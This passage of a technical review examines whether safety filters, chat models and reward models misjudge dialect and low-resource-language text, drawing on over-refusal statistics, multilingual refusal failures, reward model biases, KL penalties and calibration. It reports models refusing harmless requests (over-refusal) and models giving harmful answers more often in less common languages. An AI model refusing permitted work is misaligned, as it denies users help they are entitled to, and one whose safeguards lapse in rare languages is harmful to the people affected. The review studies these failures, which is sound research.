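The filter trained only on SAE flagged far more harmless prompts in dialect than in SAE. The 11.47-point figure is an average of absolute gaps, so it could include dialects that the filter flagged less often than SAE. But the filter's overall accuracy was 95.04%, almost exactly as expected if all its errors were harmless dialect prompts that it flagged.

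The safety data for this filter contained no dialect, so the filter can't have learned from that data to associate dialect with harm. Unfamiliarity is therefore a more plausible cause here than it is for NSFW-T. Even so, the filter is unlikely to have reverted to a default prediction on dialect prompts. Only 48% of the training prompts were harmful, so the default should have been just below the threshold of 0.5. Reverting to it would also have lowered the scores of harmful dialect prompts, but the filter flagged those as often as harmful SAE prompts.

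The filter may instead have learned to recognise the format of the prompts. The harmless ones began as short photo captions, which GPT-5.4 expanded into dense lists of keywords and camera settings. The harmful ones came from a separate benchmark, and the published examples are mostly full sentences. A filter could therefore do very well on this data by treating keyword lists as harmless and sentences as harmful. Translation into a dialect often turns the lists into something closer to sentences, which would make harmless prompts look harmful but change harmful ones little. This difference in format could also explain the balanced filter's near-perfect accuracy, which Kim and colleagues interpret as evidence that harmful and harmless content are easy to separate.

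Testing prompts with typos would help distinguish these explanations, because typos leave a prompt's format mostly intact. If the retrained filter flagged harmless SAE prompts with typos, unfamiliarity would be the more likely cause. But Kim and colleagues ran this test only on the three original filters.

Very little dialect data was enough to remove the gap. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is about 42, or eight per dialect. A filter can't learn a dialect from eight examples, so it's more likely that DistilBERT could already represent these prompts well enough and that the filter learned from the examples that harmless prompts can look like this. However, the test prompts came from the same translator and two sources as the training examples, so prompts from real dialect speakers might require more data.

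When dialect made up 0.5% of the data, showing the dialect examples more often during training reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points. A more complicated method, which focuses on the group with the highest loss, reduced it to 2.9. The results varied so much between runs that neither improvement is certain.

Kim and colleagues argue that too little dialect in the training data causes the bias in filters. Their experiment shows that this can cause bias, but not that it caused the bias in NSFW-T. NSFW-T was trained on Reddit posts, which contain plenty of casual writing, and it may have learned to associate that writing with inappropriate content.

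### Dialect instructions to chat models

Another recent experiment appears to show that dialect can make a chat model much less likely to refuse. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, 2,219 prompts from Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics. They either wrote the instruction in AAE, Singapore English or SAE, or wrote it in SAE and added that the user was Black, Singaporean or white. Qwen never refused, but they report that dialect reduced Gemma's refusals to nearly zero.

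That figure comes from comparing dialect prompts with SAE prompts that state the user's identity. Comparing them with the plain SAE instruction tests dialect better and gives a different result. Nearly all of Gemma's refusals were "soft" ones, such as asking for the full prompt instead of completing the task. Gemma gave 95 soft refusals for plain SAE (4.3% of prompts), 116 for AAE (5.2%) and 16 for Singapore English (0.7%). The difference between AAE and SAE is small enough to be due to chance.

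Soft refusals probably have little to do with safety. Gemma gave only 38 explicit refusals in the experiment, 15 of them to users who said they were white. Haq and Saldías also used only one instruction per dialect and left the Wikipedia text in standard English, so the results may depend more on those particular instructions than on the dialects.

### Harmless requests in other languages

Languages provide a broader test because some are rare in pretraining data, some are missing from safety data, and some are both. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) measured over-refusal in 60 languages. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and had a language model replace the harmful words with placeholders such as "illicit substance". They then translated these templates and filled the placeholders with either harmful or harmless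 terms, so each harmless request has the same form as a harmful one.

They then gave three open chat models further safety training in 44 of the languages, using similar data built from different requests. The other 16 languages were unfamiliar relative to this data. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused before and after the training, for selected languages and on average.

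| Language | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 10.1 | 6.4 → 5.8 |
| French | 24.0 → 4.8 | 7.3 → 17.4 | 8.4 → 2.7 |
| Vietnamese | 18.9 → 6.6 | 7.3 → 21.9 | 14.5 → 1.9 |
| Swahili | 7.1 → 10.5 | 0.3 → 45.1 | 5.8 → 5.6 |
| Yoruba | 0.0 → 27.3 | 0.6 → 9.7 | 0.0 → 14.7 |
| Irish (held out) | 3.5 → 12.0 | 4.4 → 27.1 | 0.0 → 14.8 |
| Welsh (held out) | 3.4 → 10.2 | 5.4 → 7.2 | 2.9 → 13.3 |
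| Georgian (held out) | 5.6 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.1 → 0.0 |
| Average of 43 trained languages other than English | 11.4 → 6.5 | 2.6 → 22.1 | 4.6 → 4.8 |
| Average of 16 held-out languages | 6.9 → 5.7 | 2.3 → 14.1 | 4.0 → 6.8 |

Before the extra training, all three models refused harmless requests more often in English than they did on average in other languages, though for Llama the difference could be due to chance. The same was true on a second test set and for a newer version of Apertus. The hypothesis predicts the opposite. Since the requests were designed to sound like harmful ones, the models may have been reacting to alarming phrasing that they detected best in English.

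After the training, Apertus and Olmo refused harmless requests less often in the held-out languages than in the trained ones. So a lack of safety data in a language did not in itself make these models more cautious. Llama was a partial exception, because its refusals rose in the held-out languages but hardly changed in the trained ones. The increase was uneven, with Llama refusing over 13% of harmless requests in Icelandic, Irish, Welsh and Urdu, but none in Armenian, Georgian or Zulu.

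Whether a language was familiar from pretraining may matter more than whether it was in the safety data. Before safety training, Apertus and Llama refused no harmless requests in Yoruba. Afterwards, Apertus refused harmless requests in Yoruba more often than in any other language, and Llama's refusal rate for Yoruba was among its highest, although Yoruba was in the safety data. Olmo's refusal rate for harmless requests in Swahili, which was also in the safety data, rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, while its rate for English stayed at 10%.

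A default refusal rate learned in training could explain this. The safety data contained about 208,000 examples in which the model should refuse and 201,000 in which it should help. If a model recognised the form of a request in Yoruba but not the word that made it harmful or harmless, it would have learned to refuse about half the time. Neuwinger and colleagues also mixed in about 4.5 general instructions for every safety example, which may have kept the default rate lower. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for languages such as Georgian, where refusals stayed rare.

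The training method also affected over-refusal. The first stage trained the models on example answers and raised average over-refusal to 13.4% for Apertus, 28.4% for Olmo and 14.1% for Llama. The second stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Most pairs contrasted a helpful answer to a harmless request with a refusal, and over-refusal fell to 6.3%, 19.8% and 5.3%.

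These rates probably overstate the problem. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample of the requests and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Some of the other requests could be harmful in certain contexts, so refusing them may be reasonable. A few languages also had fewer than 30 usable answers, which makes extreme rates such as the 27.3% for Yoruba unreliable.

The choice of model often affects over-refusal more than the language does. On the same test, Gemma 4 31B's over-refusal rate averaged 3.2% across all 60 languages, while GPT-OSS-20B's averaged 31.8%. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5, one of the most capable models, had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A model with a low overall rate could still have a much higher one in a rare language or dialect, because those make up so little of a typical test.

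### Harmful requests in other languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models from 2024 in 23 languages and found that they refused harmful requests less often in less common languages. If the models treated unfamiliar text as dangerous, they would be expected to refuse more often in those languages. The paper grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers often use for pretraining. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the most common languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the least common. In that last group, they refused 9.8% of harmless requests.

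If the models refused harmless requests at a similar rate in the most common languages, $d'$ fell from about 2.5 to 1.1 and $c$ rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. The models were then worse at telling harmful from harmless requests and less inclined to refuse. The hypothesis predicts that $c$ would fall instead.

Aziz and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. For a request $x$, let $h(x)$ be a model's internal representation in one of its middle layers. They averaged the representations of harmful requests and of harmless ones in ten common languages, and took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one:

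$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The harmfulness score of a request is $h(x)^\top v$, which measures how far its representation $h(x)$ lies along the direction $v$. When Aziz and colleagues removed this direction from the models' representations, refusal rates for harmful requests fell below 15% in all three models, so the direction affects whether a model refuses.

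In most of the less common languages, the score still separated harmful from harmless requests well, with an AUC above 0.85. But harmful requests scored lower than in common languages, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the models usually refuse. Adding more of the direction to the representations restored many refusals, and less common languages needed a larger amount. The models still didn't refuse some requests, so low scores don't explain every failure.

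This result resembles Kang and colleagues' account of default predictions, in which the signal weakens on unfamiliar inputs and the model falls back on a default. If a chat model's default is to answer, unfamiliar harmful requests will look safer rather than more dangerous.

Not all newer models have this weakness. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the original English requests and 0.4% of the translated ones. But Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones.

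Some models are safer outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English. Many of these configurations are the same model with different sampling settings, and 16 of the 22 are versions of Grok. On average, those 16 gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

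Grok's failures to understand the Bengali requests were too rare to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found such failures in only 2.2% of its answers. When they repeated each request ten times, the answers varied more in less common languages, which suggests that decisions are noisier in unfamiliar languages.

Grok's results could mean that it is more likely to treat any request in Bengali as harmful, as the hypothesis predicts, or that it is better at recognising harmful requests in Bengali. Testing harmless requests in the same languages would distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues tested only harmful ones.

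## Do reward models score unfamiliar text lower?

Reward models often give higher scores to common words and typical answers, but the effect is usually small. For African American English, whether scores are higher or lower depends on how researchers obtained the text. Most of the evidence is about which answers people prefer, and very little is about harm. Developers also lower the rewards of unfamiliar answers on purpose, because training tends to push a language model toward answers that its reward model overrates, and many of those are unfamiliar.

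Training on comparisons fixes no default reward, so theory alone can't predict whether unfamiliar answers will score low.

### Common words as one-word answers

Single words allow a simple test, because researchers know roughly how common each word is. Christian and colleagues, who reported the very low score for "pathologist", had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to three prompts. The prompts asked for the best, greatest or worst thing ever. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. The table shows how many models gave significantly higher rewards to more common English words.

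| Prompt | Without controls | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The control matters because positive words tend to be more common in English. They are also better answers to the "best" and "greatest" prompts, so more common words would score higher on those prompts even if frequency had no effect on reward model scores. Positive words are bad answers to the "worst" prompt, so their being more common would hide any effect of frequency that raised the scores of common words.

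Some of the effect remains, with 15 of 30 tests giving a significant result in this direction. If frequency made no difference, about one in 40 would do so by chance. The tests aren't independent, though, because the ten models come from five developers and two families of base models. Christian and colleagues compare the effect to the "mere-exposure effect", people's tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. They suspect that the reward model retains information from the pretrained model about which words are common.

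There are also clear exceptions. A small Gemma-based model gave "felicity" a higher reward than "love" (4.47 and 4.34), and "sonder", a word coined in 2012, scored almost as high (4.22).

The lowest scores have more to do with harm. The same Gemma-based model gave them mostly to slurs and words about violence. But a Llama-based model from the same developer gave them mostly to fragments of computer code, and it scored ".assertFalse" (−11.43) below "jihadists" (−11.06). Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary names for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. If so, these low scores would reflect a learned association with harm, like the toxicity classifiers' reaction to the word "gay", rather than unfamiliarity.

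### What reward models inherit from their base models

A follow-up study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, supports the idea that base models' word probabilities carry over into reward scores. It found that Llama-based reward models rank words about achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones do, while Gemma-based models rank words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The difference appeared even between reward models trained on identical preference data, and the two base models' probabilities for these words differ in the same way.

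When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed in both the reward models and the base models. Reward models therefore seem to inherit the base models' estimates of how likely a word is as an answer to a particular prompt, which differs from how common the word is in general.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that they also rank full answers from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models do. The paper reports that this tendency remains among reward models with the same training data.

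Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested familiarity to particular language models more systematically. For each of ten language models $m$, they calculated

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x)$$

where $s_m(y\mid x)$ is the log probability per byte of text that model $m$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. A positive value means that the answer is more typical of $m$'s writing than of the other models'. They compared these values with the rewards that five reward models gave to 4,800 answers.

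The rank correlations averaged only about 0.1 in strength. For some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, but in both directions, so reward models penalise the style of some language models and favour that of others. Subtracting the median removes whatever makes an answer familiar to all ten language models, so the study is evidence about familiar styles but not about whether generally unusual text scores lower.

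### African American English in 17 reward models

Dialect provides a more direct test, because researchers can change the wording while trying to keep the meaning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to translate 1,843 prompts and their answers into AAE. The prompts came from RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. Each has a better and a worse answer, and some of the prompts concern safety.

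On average, 17 reward models were 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer in AAE than in SAE. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 points for every model, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Mire and colleagues suggest that this is partly because AAE is rare in the preference data used to train reward models.

The drop in accuracy means that reward models are worse at telling the better answer from the worse one when both are in AAE. It isn't evidence that they penalize AAE, because taking two points off every AAE answer would lower both scores equally and leave the same answer ahead.

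Some of the resulting errors favour harmful answers, and some favour unnecessary refusals. When a user asked in SAE for their partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the PIN. In AAE, it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Another model handled a question about where to euthanise a sick dog well in SAE, but in AAE it scored a flat refusal above an answer with emotional support and advice to see a vet. Mire and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show which kind of error is more common.

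The researchers looked for a penalty by comparing the rewards for the same text in both dialects. They repeated this with 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAE tweets with human translations into SAE. The effect size $d$ in the table is the average difference in reward, in standard deviations, and is positive if SAE scored higher.

| | Machine-translated AAE | Human-written AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Models that scored SAE higher | 17 | 6 |
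| Models that scored AAE higher | 0 | 9 |
| Models with no significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of $d$ | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average $d$ | 0.68 | −0.07 |

The machine-translated text shows a large and consistent penalty, while the human-written text shows none on average.

Mire and colleagues also kept the prompt the same and changed only the dialect of the answer, which is the comparison that suits reward models best. With machine-translated text, all 17 models scored SAE answers higher, whether the prompt was in SAE (an average $d$ of 0.62) or in AAE (0.57). An AAE prompt therefore did little to narrow the gap. Training a chatbot with these reward models would push it to answer AAE speakers in SAE.

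A reward model that scores AAE answers lower could be right about what users prefer, even though no one would call those answers harmful. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

### Was the translation itself unfamiliar?

The machine-translated text may have scored low because it was odd, not because it was in AAE. The translation rules first changed the grammar and then respelled words to imitate pronunciation. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated social media posts translated with the respelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer in the study spells "upload" as "uploat", which few people would write in any dialect.

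If the odd spelling caused the low scores, the experiment would be evidence that reward models penalise unfamiliar text, and poor evidence that they penalise AAE. But misspellings also make an answer to a medical question look careless. Annotators would probably prefer the original, and a reward model that scored it higher would be working as intended.

The human-written pairs avoid this problem but have two others. They had no prompts, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty one, and it isn't clear how that affects the scores. Tweets are also unlike the chatbot answers that reward models are trained to score, so both versions of each tweet were probably unfamiliar.

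The two sets also differ in the direction of translation. The machine-translated pairs began as SAE, and most of the human-written pairs began as AAE. If reward models generally score original text higher than translations, they would favour SAE in the first set and AAE in the second, which could explain part of the contrast.

A better test would have AAE speakers write answers to ordinary chatbot prompts, with SAE versions of the same answers for comparison. Adding misspellings to the SAE versions would show how much odd spelling alone affects the scores.

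### When the prompt is in dialect

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) measured how unfamiliar AAE is to language models and how reward models respond to it, using reasoning problems in matching SAE and AAE versions. Nine pretrained models had a higher loss on the AAE versions, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, which means that perplexity was about 75% higher. The gap was between 0.47 and 0.66 nats for every model, so AAE was clearly less familiar.

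Ten reward models then scored the same correct answer after the SAE version of a problem and after the AAE version. If they penalised unfamiliar text, they should have scored the answer higher after the SAE version for every type of problem.

| Type of problem | Average reward with SAE prompt minus reward with AAE prompt |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
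| Planning | −0.14 |

The sign of the difference changes with the type of problem. None of these differences is larger than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the one for mathematics could be due to chance. The sign also depends on the base model. For reward models from the research institute AI2, the difference was +0.41 with the pretrained version of Llama 8B and −0.19 with the version trained to follow instructions.

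Even a consistent difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two rewards belong to different prompts. As *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains, rewards rank answers to the same prompt. A constant $c(x)$ that every answer to prompt $x$ receives therefore has no effect in training, and it may differ between the SAE and AAE versions of a problem. If $q(x,y)$ is the rest of the reward, Elle's measure is

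$$\Delta r = \left[q(x_{\text{SAE}},y) - q(x_{\text{AAE}},y)\right] + \left[c(x_{\text{SAE}}) - c(x_{\text{AAE}})\right]$$

and the second bracket could produce a difference even if the reward model ranked all answers identically after both prompts. A difference of that kind should also do little damage in RLHF, where what matters is how the possible answers to one prompt compare. The correlations that Fein and colleagues report have the same weakness, since they combine rewards for answers to 2,400 prompts.

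Scoring a wrong answer $y'$ as well would solve the problem. The term $c(x)$ cancels in the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores, $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, so one can compare that difference between dialects.

Elle also scored single tokens as answers to one question about the greatest thing ever. Some tokens appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". On average, the dialect-only tokens scored 0.55 higher, and they scored higher in each of the three text collections the tokens came from.

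This may be compatible with the apparently opposite finding that more common words score higher, because a token missing from a few collections of SAE text isn't necessarily rare. "Lil" and "wanna" are common online and in song lyrics, while "Calculate" is typical of mathematics problems and is a strange answer to the question. A proper comparison of the two findings would have to test dialect, word frequency and sentiment together.

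### Do people prefer typical answers?

A reward model could also learn to favour familiar text from the people who label its training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. In their account, the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, differ by

$$\left[t(x,y_1) - t(x,y_2)\right] + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

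Here $t(x,y)$ is the answer's actual usefulness, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a pretrained language model would produce it. If $\alpha$ is positive, people rate typical answers higher than equally useful but less typical ones.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. By these estimates, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than the other has the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

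They also checked four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because the check didn't control for correctness and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

The value of $\alpha$ may be too high because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness or length, and clear writing is probably more predictable. Some of the preference for typical answers may therefore be a preference for better ones.

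If the estimate also held for dialect, the effect would be modest. Multiplying 0.57 by the 0.56 nats that separate AAE from SAE gives 0.32, which corresponds to people preferring the SAE version about 58% of the time. This is only a rough guide because the two numbers come from different kinds of text and different language models.

The ratings in HelpSteer measure helpfulness, so the typicality bias in them is evidence that people prefer typical answers, not that they consider unusual ones dangerous. A more accurate reward model won't necessarily score unusual answers more fairly, because a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce the bias.

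### Why training finds overrated answers

Noisy scores for unfamiliar text cause trouble even if the reward model is not biased for or against such text. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, each with a true reward of 0. The reward model's errors average zero, but their standard deviation is 0.2 for the 900 familiar answers and 2 for the 100 unfamiliar ones. The highest score will then be about 0.6 among the familiar answers and about 5 among the unfamiliar ones.

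If a reward model scores an unfamiliar answer too high, a language model trained to get high rewards will learn to give that answer. Many unfamiliar answers are nonsense, so the result could be much worse than the familiar answers. Scores that are too low are harder to notice, because the language model just learns to avoid the underrated answers. Developers therefore often accept scores that are too low for unfamiliar answers to avoid ones that are too high.

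### The KL penalty

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the language model as it was before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the goal of RLHF as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the earlier model, called the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the answers that the model in training gives. Developers usually calculate it token by token. If training has raised the probability of a token from 1% to 10%, that token costs $\beta\log 10$, which is 0.23 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

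The penalty doesn't make unfamiliar answers rarer than they already were. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a theorem about the best possible solution, which Christian and colleagues write out in their follow-up. With $\beta$ defined as above, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The penalty applies only when training makes an answer more common. Suppose the reference model answers in AAE once in 10,000 times. A model that always answered in AAE, but was otherwise unchanged, would have a KL divergence of $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its answers would need to earn 0.92 more reward on average to offset the penalty.

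The KL penalty doesn't depend on content, so it is as large for a harmless change of style as for an equally large change towards harmful answers. It also leaves the reward model's errors in place. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" and recommends correcting the reward instead. According to the paper, some developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty, using fixed rules to calculate the reward.

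### Pessimistic scores from several reward models

Another safeguard is to train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average and subtract an amount that grows with the disagreement. The average offers little protection, because one reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the combined score. Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

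Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special or approximate cases of one formula,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over the rewards that the models consider plausible for the answer, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. When $\beta$ is very large, the result is close to the average reward. When it is very small, the result is close to the lowest one. A weaker KL penalty therefore calls for more pessimism about the reward.

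The table applies these rules to an invented example with three reward models and a $\beta$ of 1. The models agree about a familiar answer and disagree about an unfamiliar one.

| Rule | Familiar answer (scores 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1) | Unfamiliar answer (scores 0, 2 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Formula above | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Lowest score | 1.90 | 0.00 |

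Every rule except the average scores the unfamiliar answer well below the familiar one, although their average scores are equal. If the unfamiliar answer really is as good, its lower score is the error that the hypothesis describes for reward models, and the developer has chosen to make it. The size of the error depends on how closely disagreement between the models' scores tracks unfamiliarity. If all three models overrate an unfamiliar answer by the same amount, their scores will agree and none of these rules will lower the result.

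### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues tried a third approach, a "conservative" reward model whose unfamiliar training examples mostly have low rewards.

The goal was to make a language model write more accurate biographies and plot summaries. The conservative reward model learned from sample texts written by Llama 2 7B. An automatic fact checker scored each text, adding 2 points for every true fact and subtracting 3 for every false one. Llama 2 7B made more mistakes about subjects that were unfamiliar to it, and its texts about them got low rewards. The reward model was also built on Llama 2 7B, so the same subjects were unfamiliar to it. A standard reward model learned instead from texts by GPT-3.5, which had learned facts that Llama 2 7B had not.

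As subjects became less familiar, the standard reward model greatly overrated the texts, while the conservative one did not. Kang and colleagues then used each reward model to train language models. The table shows the average share of the language models' claims that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Further training with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
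| Further training with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative reward model greatly reduced the number of false facts and left the number of true ones about the same. The main drawback was that the text became less detailed. For the film *The Whales of August*, the model fine-tuned only on examples named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them, with some mistakes. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters who live together in Maine.

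This experiment is about factual accuracy, not harm. The low rewards for unfamiliar subjects were justified on average, because the texts about them contained more false statements. Unfamiliar dialects and styles have no such connection with falsehood, so lower rewards for them would penalise good answers without preventing many bad ones.

### The cost to harmless variety

Typicality bias and the KL penalty can reinforce each other. Zhang and colleagues put typicality bias into the formula for the best solution. For two equally useful answers, the result is

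$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With no typicality bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and equally useful answers keep their original proportions. With a positive $\alpha$, the common ones crowd out the rest. If two equally good jokes have probabilities of 75% and 25% and $\gamma$ is 2, training changes these to 90% and 10%. If $\gamma$ is 3, they become 96% and 4%.

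However, the estimate of 0.57 for $\alpha$ needs to be rescaled for this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the matching value of $\alpha$ would be 0.0057. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\gamma$ would then be about 1.06, compared with 6.7 using the unadjusted estimate. Typicality bias probably does reduce variety, but by this calculation much less than the unadjusted estimate suggests.

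The loss of variety is easy to see. When Zhang and colleagues asked a chat model for a joke about cars five times, it gave the same one each time. They then asked for several answers at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and the researchers found no loss of safety or accuracy in their tests. The chat models could therefore still produce less typical but harmless answers, but rarely did so when asked for only one.

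Reward models can't be responsible for all of this loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some families of models lose most of their variety earlier, when developers fine-tune them on example answers. It also finds that, depending on the model and dataset, a model's answers can be more varied than the human-written answers they should resemble.

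The KL penalty can even protect variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which studies models that learn to find valid paths, reports that without a KL penalty, the variety of their answers keeps falling during training. The penalty preserves some of the models' original variety but lowers their accuracy on the training problems. It helps only if the original model was reasonably good.

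The KL penalty helps preserve the variety that the reference model already has, and it makes new kinds of answers harder to learn. Some researchers add a reward bonus for answers the model has rarely tried. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that earlier versions of this bonus can fail under a KL penalty. Those versions raise the value of the best solution to the penalised problem, and each answer contributes to that value in proportion to its probability under the reference model. Most of the bonus can therefore go to answers that were already common.

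## Can recalibrating a risk score remove the effect?

Recalibration adjusts a harm classifier's scores after training, which takes much less compute than retraining it. The usual methods apply the same adjustment to every text, so they can't correct the scores of unfamiliar text separately. Using separate adjustments for familiar and unfamiliar text can undo a general rise in the scores of unfamiliar text (a criterion shift), but it can't restore a lost ability to tell harmful text from harmless text (discrimination).

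### Good calibration overall can hide a badly rated group

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts a classifier's $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose. A risk score of 0.05, for example, is a prediction of "harmless" with 95% confidence. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

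where $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in bin $m$ and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of its predictions that are correct.

In this invented example, a classifier gives each of 10,000 texts a risk score of 0.05 or 0.6, and 400 of the texts are in an unfamiliar dialect.

| | Texts scored 0.05 | Of these, harmful | Texts scored 0.6 | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8,800 | 446 (5.1%) | 800 | 560 (70%) |
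| Dialect | 200 | 4 (2%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| All | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The ECE for all texts is zero because the shares of harmful texts in the two bins, 5% and 60%, exactly match the bins' risk scores. For the dialect texts alone, the ECE is 21.5%. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 45% of the harmless dialect texts but only 3% of the harmless familiar ones.

Real classifiers can have the same problem. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier that was nearly perfectly calibrated overall but significantly miscalibrated for every identity group tested. Giving some groups more weight in training improved the ranking of texts but widened the calibration gaps. Training that focused on the group with the highest loss evened out calibration, but the classifier's confidence no longer indicated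 which texts a person should check.

ECE can also hide the direction of the errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 3% for harmful texts and 73% for harmless ones, 85% of which the model flagged. OLMo 2 7B had a much lower overall ECE than Llama (12.7% compared with 36.8%), but it missed 54% of harmful texts. The separate figures need some care, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes errors in each class. If 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are harmful, it is wrong about the other 30% with 70% confidence.

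### How well calibrated are guard models?

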